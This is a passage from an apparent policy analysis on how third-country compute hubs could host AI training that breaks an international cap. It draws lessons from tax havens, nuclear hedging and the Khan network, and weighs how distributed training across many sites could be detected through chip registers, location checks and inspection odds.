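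That is partly good news for the parties. A well-governed host could enforce an agreement if it joined, and it would probably have more to lose from a dispute with the United States and China than a state already under sanctions. But it could be a very effective haven if it stayed out. A government's competence is no guarantee that it will join, since many competent governments chose to become tax havens.

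Sorting countries into havens and non-havens hides large differences in how much secrecy they offer, and the result could change depending on which countries are listed as havens. The evidence on size is also a poor guide to compute hubs. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, as in the data, smaller countries choose to become havens, but a gigawatt of data centres needs land and a great deal of power. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, for example, each have more than 30 million people.

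### Taxing the profit when the haven stays out

Governments can sometimes remove the benefit of a tax haven without its consent. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries endorsed in 2021, sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits that large multinational companies make in each country. If a company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, its home government can collect another $10 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates may collect the money instead. The company pays 15% either way, so the haven has a reason to raise its own rate and collect the $10 million itself.

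Havens can gain from a minimum tax. In a later theoretical paper, Johannesen finds that the tax reduces profit shifting but also leads havens to raise their rates, so foreign companies pay them more. The countries that lose tax to havens may end up better or worse off overall. They clearly benefit only if the minimum is high enough to end profit shifting.

The tax also applies only to firms with annual revenue above €750 million. Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, point out that this lets countries charge small and large firms different rates. In their model, once the minimum is high enough, havens offer lower rates to firms below the threshold. A cap on training would have a threshold too, and host countries could compete for runs just under it. Those runs would be legal, but they would produce more capable models as algorithms improved.

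An equivalent rule for AI would have each party ban the sale or use of any model trained above the cap, wherever the training took place. A developer could still train in a third country but would lose its largest markets. The rule could deter a company that needed revenue, if officials could establish how much compute had gone into a model. It would do little to stop a secret government programme or a host state training a model for its own use, since neither needs customers in the United States or China.

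The minimum tax also shows how such a rule can weaken. The United States objected to other countries collecting extra tax from American companies, and in January 2026 the countries that negotiate the tax through the OECD agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from both rules that let one country tax low-taxed profits in another. A haven can still charge those companies a 15% minimum itself, but if it doesn't, other governments can no longer use the minimum tax to collect the difference. The United States still taxes these companies' foreign profits, but it pools income from different countries, so tax paid in a high-tax country can offset a low rate in a haven.

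The exemption gave companies from one country back some of the advantage of using havens, and the agreement's own members negotiated it, not the havens. A similar exemption would do even more damage to a cap on AI training. American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rule that applied to developers even when they operated abroad, but exempted American ones, would miss most of the chips it was meant to cover.

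### Where training differs from money

A company can move its profits to a haven while its factories and staff stay where they are. Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues (2024) build their model in *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* around this fact, distinguishing profits earned through real economic activity from the paper profits that companies shift. Large training runs belong with the real activity, because they need chips and power at a physical site. The Common Reporting Standard has looser rules for operating companies, on the theory that a business with premises and employees is harder to relocate.

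The supply of hardware therefore limits how much training can leak to the hubs. Banks in Hong Kong could take in all the deposits that left Jersey, but a full data centre has to remove one customer before it can take another. If many developers tried to leave at once, chip rents would rise well before the amount of training did. The deposit figures imply a leakage rate of 80% to 100%, but that looks unlikely under a high cap unless the hubs have years to build.

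Compute hubs resemble tax havens much more closely at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because two racks of chips are enough to reach it. A model's weights are also as easy to move as money, so an agreement that supervised the chips but ignored the weights would not cover the part that resembles a bank deposit.

Tax havens also don't depend on a supplier. A government can create one by passing a secrecy law, and other governments have to persuade or threaten it afterwards. A compute hub needs advanced chips, and the United States controls the export of most of them. This dependence changes the bargaining in Elsayyad and Konrad's model. The last hub outside the agreement could raise its prices but could not easily expand, and the parties to the agreement could offer it continued access to chips instead of cash.

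That leverage is weaker over chips already installed, such as those in Johor, than over future deliveries. It also depends on the United States and China both refusing to sell. If they stopped cooperating, either could supply the hubs, and as Chinese chips improved, they would become a substitute for American ones.

A high cap on AI training would also leave officials with far fewer suspects than tax authorities had. The 2009 treaties failed partly because tax authorities had to name suspects among many thousands of account holders. Very few developers can train a model at 10^27 FLOP, and few sites outside the participating states could host the training, so officials could ask about every plausible case. Treaties that provide information only on request might be adequate for a cap that high, but they would be close to useless for a cap at 10^24 FLOP.

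But a small number of runs also leaves less room for error, because one missed run could defeat a cap, while one missed account costs only the tax on it. The reporting standard is weakest where the sums are largest. In a sample of 16 countries, companies, trusts and similar entities held only 3% of reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. According to Parrinello, tax authorities could match 82% to 96% of the accounts that individuals held directly, but in Denmark and Great Britain they could trace only about 60% of the entities that mainly hold investments. The people with the most to hide had paid for structures that were harder to trace, and a developer prepared to spend a billion dollars on a forbidden run could do the same.

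## What does nuclear hedging show about why a host might stay outside?

A state with large data centres might stay outside a cap even if it doesn't plan to train a forbidden model. More than thirty countries have built plants that can make material for nuclear weapons, but only ten have built the weapons. Some of the others kept the option open because they thought it gave them protection or something to bargain with. Their record suggests that a compute hub could benefit in the same way as long as it looked restrained, and that other governments would struggle to tell what it intended. They would also find it harder to estimate the value of an option that a state may never use than the fees that tax havens wanted, which governments could sometimes replace.

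### One fuel cycle, two uses

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations need 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which can make either reactor fuel or weapons material. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. Along with mining, fuel-making and waste disposal, these steps make up the nuclear fuel cycle. A country that buys its fuel abroad can run reactors without enriching or reprocessing itself.

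Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, identifies about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries, from laboratories to commercial plants. He considers obtaining fissile material by far the hardest step towards a bomb, harder than building the weapon or fitting it to a missile. Political scientists call the ability to obtain this material nuclear latency.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China from making nuclear weapons. Article IV protects every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. It doesn't mention enrichment, and governments have long argued over whether the right covers it. In practice, members may enrich uranium if they declare the work and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Whitlark and Mehta (2019) suggest that nuclear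 latency may spread partly because the treaty system permits it.

### Keeping the option open

Levite (2002), in *Never Say Never Again*, defined nuclear hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, the option of acquiring nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technology. He included appearances because a state can gain from an option it would never use. Levite wanted to explain why 1960s forecasts of dozens of nuclear-armed states had proved wrong, and he credited mostly the political climate that the United States had created.

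Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treats hedging as one of four strategies for pursuing the bomb. A state that has decided to build one can sprint openly, work in secret, or shelter behind a powerful friend that tolerates the programme. A hedger has made no such decision. In Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), hedgers "intentionally choose to not try, yet", and they do so for different reasons:

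- Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have some of the technology but no immediate wish for a weapon.
- Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, rely on American protection and worry that it might lapse.
- Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland in the past, stand closer to a decision and lack mainly the political agreement at home to go ahead.

The examples come from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. The Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb* quotes the book's description of the hard hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never."

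Japan enriches uranium and owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. It also admits inspectors and is a close ally of the United States. Fuhrmann quotes a former Japanese defence minister as saying that the country's capability provides "a tacit nuclear deterrent".

Iran hid its main enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Fuhrmann finds strong evidence of a weapons programme in the late 1980s and 1990s, but Iran's intentions after 2003 are disputed. Since then Iran has looked most like a hard hedger, though it denies ever seeking a weapon. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president, said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, its neighbours would see that attacking it was "foolhardy". Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026.

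### Does the option bring power or trouble?

Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a state can use nuclear latency to extract concessions only if it convinces the other side both that it might build a bomb and that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. The threat isn't believable when the state has very little technology, and the promise isn't believable when the state has nearly finished a bomb. The best bargaining position is in between, at about the point where the state can produce weapons material.

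Volpe tests this argument with historical studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and his later book adds West Germany and Iran, according to New Books Network's *Leveraging Latency*. Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted while pressing the United States to return Okinawa. In the early 1970s South Korea sought the means to make plutonium in order to stop American troops from leaving. Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's enrichment, hoping for a defence treaty and conventional weapons from Washington. These cases are good evidence that governments try this strategy, but weaker evidence of how often it works. Volpe says some threats won nothing and others provoked a damaging backlash.

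Fuhrmann measures how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He compares the change after one rival gained an enrichment or reprocessing capability with the change in similar pairs. When the state that gained the capability was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions became 8–12% more alike for at least six years, but when it was racing, they became 10–32% less alike.

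He also finds that restrained states had fewer international crises, and that American allies among them eventually received more US troops. States without restraint faced a significant risk of preventive attack. He argues that latency can deter an opponent who fears that a challenge would start a weapons programme, or who suspects that a bomb already exists. But the same fear can encourage an opponent to strike first, so the latent state must also reassure its opponents.

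UN votes measure influence only indirectly, and judgments about restraint are partly subjective. Fuhrmann says that officials within a single government often disagree about another country's intentions. He therefore came to treat the statistics as secondary to his historical cases.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used data on latency and a range of military and bargaining outcomes and reached a much less favourable conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to do Iran more harm than good, even with the 2015 agreement in place. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because an average across all latent states can hide gains for restrained states and losses for those that seem to be racing. The remaining disagreement is over whether restraint makes a latent state safer than it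 would be without the technology.

### Breakout time and the Iran agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year, rather than two or three months, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, so that other governments could notice a violation and respond. This period, called breakout time, did not include the additional time needed to build the weapon.

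The formula resembles the one for a training run:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ (centrifuges × work each does per year)

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). By the IAEA's yardstick, one bomb needs about 28 kg of uranium at 90%. Each kilogram takes about 193 SWU to make from natural uranium, 52 from uranium at 3.67%, and only 2 from uranium at 60%. Most of the work comes early because the machines must process so much material to collect so little uranium-235. (The exact figures depend on how much of it the operators leave in the waste.)

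The agreement therefore limited the stockpile as well as the machines. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. It could keep up to 300 kg of uranium gas, containing about 200 kg of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. The table assumes that each centrifuge does 0.9 SWU a year and that operators lose no time preparing the equipment.

| Situation | Starting material | Work for one bomb | Centrifuges | Breakout time |
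|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | Ample uranium at about 3.67% | 1,500 SWU | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Under the agreement | 200 kg at 3.67%, the rest natural | 4,400 SWU | 5,060 | Almost 12 months |
| With a stock at 60% | Enough at 60% for one bomb | 60 SWU | 10,000, for comparison | 2 to 3 days |

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. It eventually enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit, as AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) recounts. In 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

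On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

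The bombing also ended most of the inspections. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency has had no access to the bombed sites since. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in June 2025 but never let inspectors visit.

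Iran's damaged nuclear programme still had some bargaining value. In June 2026, during the second war, Trump signed a deal that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and let it sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Iran was also offering to open the Strait of Hormuz, so the uranium can't explain the whole concession. The deal soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

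In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, later said Iran had made the inspectors' return conditional on a wider political agreement. By December Trump was saying the United States no longer wanted an agreement, according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*.

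Iran's experience fits Mehta and Whitlark's warning better than Rafsanjani's prediction, though it is only one case. It also shows that an agreement can collapse because a major power leaves. Any promise the United States and China made to a hub would depend on both staying in the agreement, and a host might keep its capacity partly in case one of them left.

### Why guaranteed fuel did not settle the matter

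If a country enriches uranium only because it fears losing its supply of reactor fuel, other governments can offer to guarantee that supply. The IAEA keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough for one large reactor. Members can draw on it if their normal supply fails for reasons outside their control. Russia keeps a similar reserve. In 2005 it offered Iran a share in a joint company that would enrich uranium for Iran in Russia, but Iran insisted on keeping enrichment at home.

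A fuel-supply guarantee gives a country reactor fuel but not the option to build a weapon, so a country that wants to keep that option has a reason to decline. But a government may also decline because it distrusts the supplier, wants its own fuel industry, or objects to giving up something that other countries keep. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show that it plans to build a weapon. The UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, while Saudi Arabia has long resisted doing so.

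The parties to a cap would face the same difficulty if they offered supervised compute to states that joined. A hub that wanted computing only for its hospitals and companies might accept, but one that wanted an independent capability might refuse, even if it planned no prohibited training run.

### What a hub's silence would mean

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes guarding advanced AI chips somewhat as governments guard material for bombs. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on nuclear inspections for ways to check limits on AI. The research on hedging described above concerns nuclear technology, so applying it to a compute hub is an inference, which depends on the host wanting some of the same things as states that hedge.

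A host might well stay outside a cap. Data centres are lawful and bring in revenue, and Gulf governments have made them a matter of national prestige. A host might also object to the cap's terms. India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory because five countries may keep their nuclear weapons. Similarly, a cap agreed by Washington and Beijing would leave American and Chinese developers with the strongest existing models unless it required them to give those models up. A third country could reasonably complain that it was joining at a disadvantage.

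A host's absence would therefore be weak evidence that it plans to train. Suppose one host in ten plans to train a forbidden model, and all of these hosts stay outside, along with six in ten of the others. Of a hundred hosts, 64 would be outside, and only 10 of those would plan to train. Learning that a host had stayed outside would raise the probability that it plans to train from 10% to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever harmless reasons for staying outside are common.

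Hosting data centres may not be enough to make a host's threat credible if foreign companies own and run the chips. But some hosts have their own experience of training large models. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The institute used Amazon's cloud, so the model is better evidence of skill than of owning the machines.

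The level of the cap would also affect what a hub could demand for joining. Malaysia could ask a lot for its signature under a cap near 10^27 FLOP, but much less under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which developers could break in almost any country.

A checkpoint trained to just below the cap is roughly comparable to Iran's 60% enriched uranium. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a host that wanted to appear restrained could openly train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and keep the checkpoint. It would then need only another 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the total, to reach the cap. Parties that watched only for new chips would miss how much of the training the host had already done.

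Narang's sheltered strategy suggests another danger. In the 1980s the United States largely tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The United States now has military bases and large investments in the Gulf. If a host there began a forbidden run, Washington might be slow to act against a partner it needed, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had approved the run.

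### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known illegal supplier of centrifuges, worked through two countries that are now building large data centres. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and helped Pakistan build its bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled much of the trade from a computer company in Dubai, where export controls were light and goods could easily be moved from one ship to another.

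In 2001 Tahir arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company, to make centrifuge parts for Libya. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the company had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. If so, the network could use an ordinary factory without its managers knowing what the parts were for.

American and British intelligence services, not inspectors, uncovered the trade. They had followed the network for years, and in October 2003 they arranged for the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, to divert to Italy. Officials there found containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December and handed over documents that revealed more of the network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

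A company that sells chips to a hub may know as little about who will end up using them as Scomi's managers did. The Khan case also suggests that parties would depend heavily on informants and intercepted messages. But centrifuge parts had to travel to Libya by sea, where a navy could stop them, whereas a developer can send a checkpoint over a network to chips that reached the host legally years earlier.

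The pasts of the UAE and Malaysia do not make them unwilling partners. The UAE adopted an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia adopted one in 2010. In July 2025 Malaysia used its law to require permits for exporting advanced American AI chips, including chips only passing through the country.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so a state can store it and decide decades later whether to build a weapon. Chips wear out, and a hub that stops buying new ones soon falls behind the largest training runs. Under a fixed cap, though, an old cluster would stay useful to an evader until it failed.

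A hub also depends on its supplier for longer than a nuclear program does, which makes hedging with compute harder to sustain. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges despite sanctions, but most hosts would still need a foreign maker for replacement chips and software updates.

An enrichment plant that switches from reactor fuel to weapons material usually has to change how its centrifuges are connected or what goes into them, and inspectors with cameras and samples have a fair chance of noticing. A data centre might be able to switch from serving customers to training without any such visible change.

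Inspectors can also check a nuclear plant's records against its material:

unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors weigh and sample the uranium to check each reported figure. The result is never exact, but a large gap requires an explanation. Training uses electricity and chip time, neither of which leaves anything to weigh. An operator could draw up a similar balance of chip-hours, but the figures would come from its own logs unless someone measured the use independently.

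The products differ too. Iran's uranium exists in one place at a time, even if nobody outside the country knows where. Once a host has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another country in hours, and destroying the data centre will not remove those copies.

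## Does spreading chips over many sites make evasion harder to detect?

Splitting one campus into several large sites would barely hide it, because each site would still need a great deal of electricity. Many small sites would be harder to find, especially under a low cap, but each one adds another chance of exposure. If the sites are in several states, each host might see only its own part of a training run that breaks the cap. Even when other governments know exactly where a data centre in a third country is, they may not know what it computes.

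### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE is reportedly planning to split up the largest AI campus in the Gulf, for reasons unrelated to a cap. The 5 GW campus, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), was to occupy a single 26-square-kilometre site. In September 2026 Reuters reported that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

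The story relies on six unnamed people, four of whom described the network. They said Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing on Gulf states, in the attacks that also damaged Amazon's data centres. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. Two of the people said facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The first phase would continue at the original site with some added protection.

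G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign, replying that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan.

The motive is defence, and nothing in the report suggests that the UAE wants to avoid inspectors. The new layout would still make inspectors' work harder, because an underground hall is harder to see in satellite images. The UAE would also have a good reason to refuse entry to a mountain site that held military data, whatever else was inside.

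Even if the UAE divided the 5 GW equally among ten sites, each would be hard to miss. At full load, each would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, more than the roughly 3 TWh that The National reports all the country's data centres used in 2025. Every site would also need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, which would make dispersal expensive and give outside observers more to look for.

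Each of the ten sites would also be a very large data centre. At the ratio of chips to power planned for the first phase, 500 MW would support about 630,000 H100-equivalents, so an evader that controlled one site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 46 days without the other nine.

### How one model can train at several sites

In conventional training, groups of chips work on different data and merge their corrections to the model after every step, so one slow group delays all the others.

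Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that needs far less communication. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. It then reports how far its weights have moved:

correction from one site = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The sites average these corrections, use the result to update the shared model and continue training from there. If they exchange corrections every 24 steps instead of every step, they send one twenty-fourth as much data. A later version sends the model in pieces, which spreads the traffic over time.

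In the newest version, sites no longer have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that updates the shared model once a minimum number of sites have reported. A site that fails can rejoin later. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Links that fast are already fairly common between data centres. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for the conventional method.

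The loss of quality was very small in these tests. The team's conventionally trained models averaged 64.4% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for models trained with the new method. But the method needs careful tuning. In one test on a mix of faster and slower chips, the central program moved on as soon as one group had reported, and the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the other groups brought it back up to 37.0.

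Splitting a run can even save time at very large scale, because a failure in one place doesn't stop work elsewhere. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips in eight independent groups, 88% of their time went into useful training, compared with 58% for a single group that could carry on without its failed parts.

These results come from fairly small models. One of the larger comparisons trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about a thirtieth of MIRI's ceiling. The developers expect the method to work better as models grow, but they have an interest in its success. They also used only thousands of real chips to simulate the failures of a million.

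Large developers had already trained models across several data centres using more conventional methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) gives Google's Gemini as an example and distinguishes this practice from training by volunteers over the internet. According to Scher and Thiergart, Google linked its sites with its own high-speed network. Companies also have an ordinary reason to split a run, which is to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that they could build in several places that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. A link between two data centres is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing.

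### How large the runs over the internet have become

Training over ordinary internet connections lags well behind. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes a researcher named Erdil, who thought training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible, but training one across several small data centres was more plausible. The largest DiLoCo-trained model the article mentioned had 10 billion weights.

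*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper calls it the largest collaborative run of this kind. Participants used data-centre chips in many places, joined and left as they liked, and compressed the corrections they exchanged by a factor of more than 146.

That run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, again by the six-operations estimate, which is about half of MIRI's ceiling and less than a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used more training data. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Because the two models were trained on different data, the comparison can't show how much distributing the training hurt performance, but the method can produce a useful model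 of this size.

Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but were growing faster, by a factor of 20 a year compared with 5, as Import AI (2026) reported in January. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. If a cap stopped frontier runs from growing, the gap would close in a little over two years.

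That extrapolation probably overstates future growth. A field that starts small can grow quickly for a while, and the next large public run was smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that volunteers helped to train between 14 May and 23 June, using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's total. Both projects also recruited participants openly, which a secret run could not do, so neither is evidence that a network of this size could stay hidden.

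### Small sites and the registration limit

Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that sites could together exceed proposed training thresholds even if each stayed below registration limits, such as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. This would cost more than using a single large cluster.

In April 2026 MIRI changed its proposal to deal with this. Its original definition treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 Gbit/s or worked together on a task. The proposal therefore already forbade distributed training, but inspectors who found one small site might not have been able to show that it was working with others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory. A cluster with more than 1,280 GB of the fast memory attached to AI chips would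 also have to register, even if its computing capacity is below the old limit.

The figure is the combined memory of 16 H100s, at 80 GB each. Memory matters because the chips have to hold the model while they train it, and some chips have more memory relative to their speed than others. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require an evader to use five times as many sites. These estimates come from a simulator that extends published results to scales nobody has tried.

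MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a frontier training run spread over tens of thousands of sites could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit each one. A run just above 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer chips and people, so investigators would have less to find. The amendment therefore protects a high cap better than the low cap in MIRI's own draft.

Sites of intermediate size are also a concern. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centres, and suppose that splitting them adds 30% to the cost of a run. They think a government determined to cheat would accept that. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 38 days instead of 29. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal a site that small. In a country with a complete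 register, the 5,000 chips at each site would be far above the limit, so failing to declare them would itself be a violation.

### What detection rests on

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. Most data centres have no AI chips, and many small ones together could do the work of a large one, but fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips. The parties could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it through every sale. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which means a large part of the register could begin with one company.

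The register would also need to include chips that companies have already bought. If there are 32 million H100-equivalents worldwide, as estimated earlier, a first count that missed 1% would leave 320,000 unaccounted for. Somebody who brought them all into one efficient run could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 90 days, but that is very unlikely because the chips would belong to many different owners. The missing 1% would still be more than enough for a run at MIRI's ceiling.

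Once the chips are on the register, inspectors could visit them, or the chips could report their own location. To check location remotely, several servers in known places send signals to a chip, which replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, since network traffic could also delay it. The check is too coarse to show, for example, whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the border in Johor. Scher and Thiergart warn that it also fails if someone extracts the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

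Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it. A registered chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every location check while a foreign developer uses it for a forbidden training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists renting compute abroad as one way around such controls.

Evidence of evasion also comes from insiders and financial records. Rahman recommends whistleblower programmes and forensic accounting along with chip tracking. Building a network gives accountants a lot of spending to trace. At the price MIRI gives for a 16-chip cluster, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, before buildings and electricity, although intermediaries can make it harder to tell who paid.

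Employees may know more about a secret project than any accountant. MIRI's draft offers rewards and legal protection to researchers who report such projects, and it allows challenge inspections of suspected sites at short notice. Both measures are much less effective in a third country, which has no duty to admit inspectors. The training may also be legal there, so a worker who reported it could be breaching a confidentiality contract with no protection under local law.

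### The odds of finding a network

Adding sites increases the chance that an inspector finds at least one of them. If every site has the same chance of discovery in a year, and finding one has no effect on the others, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − chance for each site)^(number of sites)

If each of 100 sites independently has a 1% chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With ten sites, it is just under 10%. Spreading chips out therefore helps an evader only if the small sites are much harder to find than the large one they replace. The 100 sites in this example would be no safer for the evader than one large site with a 63% chance of being found.

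The 1% is invented, and the assumption that each site's discovery is independent is doubtful. Sites in one network may share a landlord, a supplier or technicians, and an informer who knows about one may know about all of them. They may also share a protector, such as the host government. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government is shielding the whole network, in which case inspectors find nothing, and that otherwise each site has a 2% chance of discovery. The average is still 1% per site, but the chance of finding at least one falls to 43%.

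| 100 sites, with an average yearly chance of discovery of 1% each | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| Inspectors find at least one, if discoveries are independent | 63% |
| Inspectors find at least two, if discoveries are independent | 26% |
| Inspectors find at least one, if the host may be shielding them all | 43% |
| Inspectors find at least one, if they can only find all or none | 1% |

The last row is the least likely to produce a discovery, but that discovery would expose the whole network.

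Finding one site doesn't prove that a network exists. A cluster below the registration limit is legal and might belong to a university or a small company. Suppose a country has 900 harmless small clusters and 100 in a secret network, and inspectors are equally likely to find any of them. The first one they find has a 10% chance of belonging to the network, and they would need records or a witness to connect it to the others. A second suspicious site would help, but even if discoveries are independent, the chance of finding two within a year is only 26%.

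Closing the site might not stop the run either, because training methods that tolerate failed machines can also tolerate the loss of a site. Inspectors would still gain a great deal if the site's records or staff led them to whoever was coordinating the work.

### Sites in several states

Borders pose little technical obstacle to training a model across several sites. Participants trained Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections, and Google researchers have trained one model on two generations of the company's chips without losing quality. This second result could help a developer whose hubs bought their chips in different years.

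The main difficulty for the parties is adding up the compute. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP and a developer uses 4 × 10^26 in each of three countries. The run totals 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and breaks the cap, but each host sees only 40% of the cap being used. All three could report honestly, and nobody would notice the breach unless someone combined their records and recognised that they concerned the same model. Scher and Thiergart report that previous work calls this structured training, after the financial practice of splitting a large transaction into smaller ones that banks don't have to report.

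Such a run could fail in more ways than one in a single country. Three governments could discover it, and any of them could shut down the part on its territory or tell the parties about it. The developer would also have staff or suppliers in three countries. This makes it a poor choice for a secret state programme that already has one friendly host. It might suit a company that expects no host to look closely at a customer below the cap.

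### Seeing a site and knowing its workload

Satellite images can give a rough idea of a large campus's computing capacity, but they don't show whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers.

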